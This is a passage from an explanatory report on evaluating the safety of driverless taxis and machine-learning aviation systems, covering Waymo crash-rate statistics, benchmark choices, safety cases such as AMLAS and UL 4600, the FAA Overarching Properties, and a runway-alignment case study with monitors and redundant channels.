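| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and in earlier data other drivers usually ran into its cars.

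Those data come from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

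The smaller categories were inconclusive. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. For cyclists, Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer data cover more miles and show large reductions in both cases.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

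### What the record supports so far

The record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's taxis have been in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on surface streets in these cities. According to the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But empty cars cannot explain the similar reduction in crashes that deploy airbags.

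A claim about deaths is harder to support. Waymo's total almost equals the 272 million miles from the failure-free formula, but the formula requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not separate deaths from serious injuries in its comparison. The formula also uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. None or one would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would not. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

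An authority also has to decide which crashes count before looking at the data. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Few people would blame the Waymo, but a comparison of all crashes in which a vehicle was involved has to include such cases for both automated and human-driven cars.

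The record does not show that the taxis are as safe as a careful, sober driver, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record does not cover driving in snow or other companies' vehicles.

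### Updates, new cities and changed conditions

The formulas assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because dividing them by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Its record therefore describes an average of past versions rather than the version now on the road.

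Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old record counts after an update. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence, 170 million. Only miles driven after the update can remove the doubt about whether it introduced a fault. The 170 million miles exceed the 69 million the old version needed because the strong prior applied only to the old version.

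The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city. The human injury-crash rate in Waymo's data ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which suggests how much driving difficulty can vary. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this reasoning to changes of season within one city, which make rain, darkness and glare more or less common.

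Conditions can also change from one day to the next. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a specific defect if the situation that triggers it is rare.

Repetition also weakens a record, because 10,000 taxi trips down the same quiet street are not 10,000 independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts the tests are independent, a growing run of successes eventually reduces confidence, because it starts to look like one test repeated. A few scattered failures can restore confidence by showing that the tests vary.

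### Under-reporting and the choice of benchmark

Automated cars record every minor collision, while human drivers often don't report theirs, so comparing raw counts makes automated cars look less safe than they are. Correcting too much for this under-reporting makes them look safer than they are. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so a national estimate of it may not fit the places where the company operates. Waymo's count of serious injuries is also incomplete, because it relies on police reports and the company marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot obtain a report in time.

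The result of a safety comparison can depend more on the human benchmark than on the cars' own record. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study estimates 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes an adjustment for unreported crashes and focuses on the dense districts its taxis serve. The IIHS study uses police reports without that adjustment and includes Oakland and surrounding areas. Both find that Waymo's injury crash rate is much lower than the human rate, by 90% and 76% respectively, but a system with a smaller advantage could pass one comparison and fail the other.

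Comparing rates in different units can also reverse a result. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet as safe as human drivers would appear more than 70% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

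Developers once also publicized how many times a human test driver had to take over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against using this count as safety evidence. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and fail more often to take over when they should, and a company judged on takeovers has a reason to discourage them.

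### A running estimate for authorities

The law already requires companies to report certain crashes. If they also reported mileage, an authority could update its estimate of the crash rate every month, but it would still have to allow for chance. Waymo reported a reduction in serious-injury crashes of 92% in its data to December 2025, 94% in its data to March (Waymo, 2026), and 95% in its data to June. This does not show that the cars improved, because the percentages imply only about three such crashes by each date. One more by June would have lowered the June figure to 93%.

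Injury crashes of any severity are common enough to reveal a sudden change in the crash rate. Waymo's fleet averages about 7 in every 10 million miles, which it now drives in roughly two and a half weeks. An authority could investigate whenever the count for one such period reached 14. If the crash rate had not changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If a software update doubled the rate, the count would reach 14 in about half of the periods. The same method would be far too slow for serious-injury crashes, which the fleet has only about once in 90 million miles.

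A regulator could also use the estimate to decide how fast a fleet may grow. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands in stages. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance of operating without failure for a set future period. Early mistakes then affect few people, and each safe period supports a longer or larger deployment.

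The United States has no national requirement to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. For companies that don't publish their mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. The table is based mainly on the IIHS recommendations.

| What the authority should receive | Reason |
|---|---|
| Miles per month and location, with and without a human driver | Nobody can calculate a rate without them |
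| One main record for each crash | In the IIHS study, 1,692 records described only 977 incidents |
| Injuries graded on the scale that police use | Other scales do not match the human data |
| Standard codes for damage and type of crash | Researchers now have to interpret written descriptions, some of them entirely blacked out |
| Whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact | Current reports cover any crash with automation active in the previous 30 seconds |
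| The software version, for both miles and crashes | Crashes after an update can then be compared with those before it |

The last row is not among the IIHS recommendations. Without it, an authority that saw the crash rate rise could not tell whether a new version, a new city or heavier traffic had caused the increase.

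## How separate results are combined into one safety argument

An applicant seeking approval for a driverless taxi may have thousands of local proofs, a list of simulated failures, a robustness score and a few million test miles. None of these results alone shows whether the taxi is safe enough to use. A safety case combines them into a written argument that it is, which an authority can check step by step. The UN driving rules require a safety case, and researchers have proposed similar arguments for aircraft.

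### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in stated conditions and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing this structure. The table shows one branch of an invented case for the taxi.

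| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi detects pedestrians well enough to drive in this city at up to 50 km/h |
| Strategy | Argue separately for dry weather, rain and darkness |
| Sub-claim | In rain, the taxi misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians |
| Evidence | No misses in 40,000 recorded encounters in rain |
| Assumption | The wipers keep the camera lens clear |
| Known doubt | Few of the recorded pedestrians carried umbrellas |

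Specialists call a known doubt a defeater because it could defeat the argument if nobody answers it. The applicant might answer this one by recording more people with umbrellas or by accepting a weaker claim. The argument holds only while its assumptions hold, so a broken wiper undermines the sub-claim even though the test results have not changed.

A mathematical proof is also evidence in the case. *Assurance cases*, a web page from the research institute SRI, explains that formal verification shows that one mathematical model agrees with another. Other parts of the case have to connect those models to the real system.

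### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages, each of which ends with a ready-made pattern of argument for the developers to fill in:

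1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet. For example, when the car is 50 meters from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits. The box that the detector draws around a person might have to be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits.
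3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep a separate set for verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, proof or both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions in service.

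A proof in the fifth stage needs much the same support as one under DO-333, namely a faithful formula and an accurate mathematical model of the network. Hawkins and colleagues add that a proof about small pixel changes reveals little about how a network performs in rain.

The last stage can compensate for a weak model. In one example, a detector that is right in 80% of camera frames feeds a system that accepts the majority answer from several frames. If errors were independent, the majority answer from five frames would be right 94% of the time. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, so the applicant has to measure the combined result.

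AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole vehicle are correct. The York group has since proposed a wider argument that covers the whole system, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to programs that learn by trial and reward. The stages are harder to separate for these programs, because the reward chosen in the fourth stage affects which situations the program explores, and therefore the data specified in the third.

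### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It was first published in April 2020, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes an edition that added trucks. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, but it does not test the product. When the standard was published, the safety researcher Phil Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product."

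The topics include foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A taxi developer would have to explain what happens if someone covers a camera. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the lists are not exhaustive, and the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Developers are expected to add whatever else matters for their product.

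Experts on the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case, while another assessor mainly checks whether it is complete and traceable. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the resulting report states how far the developer has met the standard without revealing the contents of the safety case. An authority that receives only this report can learn that the developer addressed the problem of covered cameras, but not whether the solution works.

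### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA have supported a more general approach for aircraft, which could become an alternative to detailed standards such as DO-178C. Its working group reduced the aims of existing standards to three properties, defined by Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need.
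- **Correctness:** the product does what that description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Stakeholder needs include those from regulations and the safety assessment. Intent therefore fails if everyone forgot to require a runway camera to work at night. Correctness fails if the description includes night landings but the camera cannot handle them. Innocuity concerns extra behavior, such as steering toward a bright advertising sign.

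The working group also tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group published the properties without the criteria. An applicant must therefore propose its own argument and evidence, with more rigor at higher assurance levels. The authority must judge them without published criteria.

### A worked case: steering after touchdown

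In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at GE companies that applies the properties to a level A function. The engineers invented a system that keeps an aircraft pointing along the runway center after it lands. The report does not represent FAA policy, and nobody has proposed the system for approval.

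Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate perception channel. Each channel has a filter that blocks unusual images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A flight management computer compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. In one version a pilot can override the system, and in the other no human is involved.

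The engineers identified failure conditions at three levels and rated them all catastrophic.

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering; incorrect steering |
| All perception channels together | No position or heading data; dangerously misleading data |
| One network | Wrong output on a distorted image; no output because the filter blocked an unfamiliar image |

They present these as examples, not a complete list. To study the network, they used the flight simulator images of taxiing that Katz and colleagues published in 2021. They compared five versions of a small network, four each trained in a single condition and one trained in all four conditions. The table gives the error on test images, where lower is better.

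| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on everything has the lowest error of the networks at night, but that error is still four to six times as large as its error in the other conditions. The score combines the squared errors in position and heading. If it is their sum in meters and degrees, a score of 15.7 could mean a typical error of about 4 meters with a perfect heading, or about 4 degrees with a perfect position. An authority would need the position and heading errors reported separately.

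The images are also weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, about 179,000 for training and 26,000 for testing, because they all show one simulated runway from a camera on the right wing. They provide no direct evidence about the channels on the nose and left wing.

The example requirements have gaps too. One requires each channel to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centerline but sets no limit on the error, so a network could be 20 degrees off and still comply. Another requires the training data to include all known variations that can affect the output, but a network trained on such data could still give wrong outputs for some of those variations. Paul and colleagues call the second requirement notional and treat its quality as outside the scope of their study.

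### Which premises the tools can support

The argument for each property rests on premises, and each premise needs its own evidence. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) sets out eleven premises for a level D battery monitor, and the 2026 study adjusted them for the runway system. The table combines two closely related premises and shows what each kind of result could contribute to each premise. A dash means the result contributes little or nothing.

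| Premise | Proof | Stress test | Robustness score | Service record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | | | | |
| The requirements cover every stakeholder need | – | Can reveal a gap | – | Can reveal a gap |
| Engineers have a way to verify each requirement | – | – | – | – |
| The development data contain no incorrect or malicious examples | – | – | – | – |
| The design provides for unusual inputs | – | – | – | – |
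| **Correctness** | | | | |
| Developers trained the model on the intended data | – | – | – | – |
| The test data represent operating conditions | – | – | – | Supports |
| The component meets its requirements | Supports, for stated inputs | Can disprove | Supports, for tested changes | Supports, if failures are not too rare to measure |
| The component handles unusual inputs correctly | – | Can disprove | Supports, for tested changes | Limited support |
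| **Innocuity** | | | | |
| The safety assessment identifies every dangerous failure | – | Can reveal a gap | – | Can reveal a gap |
| Requirements on the component or later equipment deal with each failure | Supports, for simple logic | Can disprove | – | Limited support |

None of the four kinds of result provides evidence for the premises about verification plans, clean development data, provision for unusual inputs and the data actually used in training. To assess those premises, an authority needs plans, design documents, label checks and training records. A network with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test if its trigger never appeared in the tests.

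Earlier research on simulated taxiing shows how results would fit into the table. The proof by Katz and colleagues would support the claim that the component meets its requirements, but only for images their generator can produce. In their stress test, Julian and colleagues found failures that the requirements must rule out or other equipment must prevent.

Innocuity is the hardest property to support, because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements and so cannot tell which parts are unwanted. Paul and colleagues therefore support it indirectly, by arguing that if the safety assessment identifies every dangerous failure, and requirements deal with each one, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. The conclusion follows from the premises, but they concede that the list of failures is hard to prove complete for a system operating in the real world.

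They also leave several technical questions for later work, including how to define an unusual image, how to test efficiently whether data are representative, how to estimate a model's failure probability and how to detect its failures in operation. Without answers, an applicant could not complete the argument at level A.

### Monitors, backups and redundant channels

Good system architecture reduces how much engineers must prove about the network in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues note that if conventional equipment can also do the job, engineers may be able to place lighter requirements on the learned component. Adelard's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), likewise recommends analyzing the whole system before focusing on the AI inside it.

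A common design adds a monitor and a simple backup to the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that detect unsafe or unexpected behavior and switch to a safe alternative. For the taxi, a radar-based program might brake whenever an object ahead is too close, regardless of the camera network's output. Engineers can write requirements for that program and test it in the usual way. But the backup must act early enough to help and be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but not on a railway crossing.

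The monitor also has to be very reliable. Suppose the runway network gives a dangerously wrong answer in one landing in 10,000, and each flight lasts an hour. To meet the target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, the monitor could miss at most one dangerous error in 100,000. By the formula for failure-free tests, engineers would have to test it on 300,000 such errors without a miss, and those errors would have to resemble the ones that occur in service.

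Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong answers. In the lamp-identification system that Luettig and colleagues studied, a network called an autoencoder compresses each electrical measurement and then tries to reconstruct it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the measurement is unlike the training data. The same method can work for images, but a system can still give a wrong answer for an image that resembles its training data.

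In the runway results, the error of the network trained on morning images was about 45 times as large at night as in the morning, and a filter could block night images by checking brightness. The error only doubled in the afternoon, but afternoon images look much like morning ones, so a filter strict enough to block them might also block many good images. That would be dangerous in this system, because losing the data from all three channels is as catastrophic as receiving misleading data.

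Redundant channels help when they fail at different times. If each of three channels is wrong once in 1,000 landings, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion landings. But if 1% of those errors have a cause that affects every channel, such as darkness or a wet runway, all three will be wrong together about once in 100,000 landings, which is 10,000 times as often.

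Networks trained on similar data are likely to share weaknesses. None of the five runway networks had an error below 15.7 at night, so combining them would not restore daytime accuracy. Paul and colleagues require the flight computer to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule would miss cases where two or three channels agree on the same wrong answer. It also does not specify how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 50 meters per second travels 50 meters before the warning. In the version without a pilot, nobody is there to respond to the warning.

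A different kind of sensor would give more protection than another camera. Many large airports transmit a radio signal along the runway centerline, and a conventional program could compare it with the cameras' estimate. Luettig and colleagues' safety assessment of emergency lighting similarly calls for dissimilar, redundant parts so that one cause cannot disable the whole function.

### Criticisms and replies

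The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook problems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that safety cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It proposes that developers search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and write counterarguments to their own claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes two workshops that tried this with British defense officials and outside experts.

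*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, especially when the developers dismiss it. A reviewer could then see why the developers thought the missing umbrellas did not matter. Language models may help find doubts, and *CoDefeater* (2024) describes a small trial on two existing cases with 103 and 20 known doubts. People can check any doubt a model suggests, but they can take little reassurance from a model finding none.

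A combined safety argument can also be too large to review easily. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the method. At that rate, a taxi with a dozen learned components would have about 400 for those components alone. Standard argument patterns make review faster because assessors know where to look, but Paterson and colleagues warn that using a pattern in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Software can also trace the links between hazards, requirements and test results, as in the 2023 battery study. It can find requirements that have no test, but people still have to decide whether the existing tests are adequate.

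High confidence in each premise does not by itself justify equally high confidence in the conclusion. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the eleven premises from the battery study. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all the premises are true is only 57%. If it is unknown how the doubts are related, the probability could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. An applicant could raise the 57% to 77% without new evidence by merging the eleven premises into five broader ones and rating each at 95%. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigor.

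*Assurance 2.0* partly answers this objection by calling for reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the premises are true. This makes the argument clearer, but an authority still needs a statistical method, such as conservative Bayesian inference, to obtain a probability of failure.

Critics have also called the Overarching Properties too abstract to use. Daw and Holloway reply with 14 case studies, five of them on systems that use AI. They report that applying the properties to the lamp-identification system revealed problems with the operational design domain and test coverage that other approaches had left implicit. Both researchers have worked on the properties, so they are not neutral. They describe the studies as explorations of possible means of compliance rather than approvals.

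One of those studies, on a battery monitor, could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data were not representative enough. In the version by Paul and colleagues, engineers had trained the network on data from a single battery. Daw and Holloway say the study did establish Innocuity, which is puzzling because the 2023 argument for Innocuity depends on Correctness. An authority should therefore check how the three arguments depend on one another before accepting any one of them on its own.

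Recent reviews find that the field has many partial methods but no agreed way to combine them. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) summarizes a review by Silva Neto and colleagues, who selected 329 relevant publications from 5,090 and concluded that the most important thing missing was an integrated framework for assurance. Most of that work concerned automated driving, so it may not transfer to aviation. The paper also describes a method that Schnitzer and colleagues tried on a driverless train. The method links each safety concern to evidence that engineers can test, but several concerns have no universal measure, and some judgments still depend on experts.
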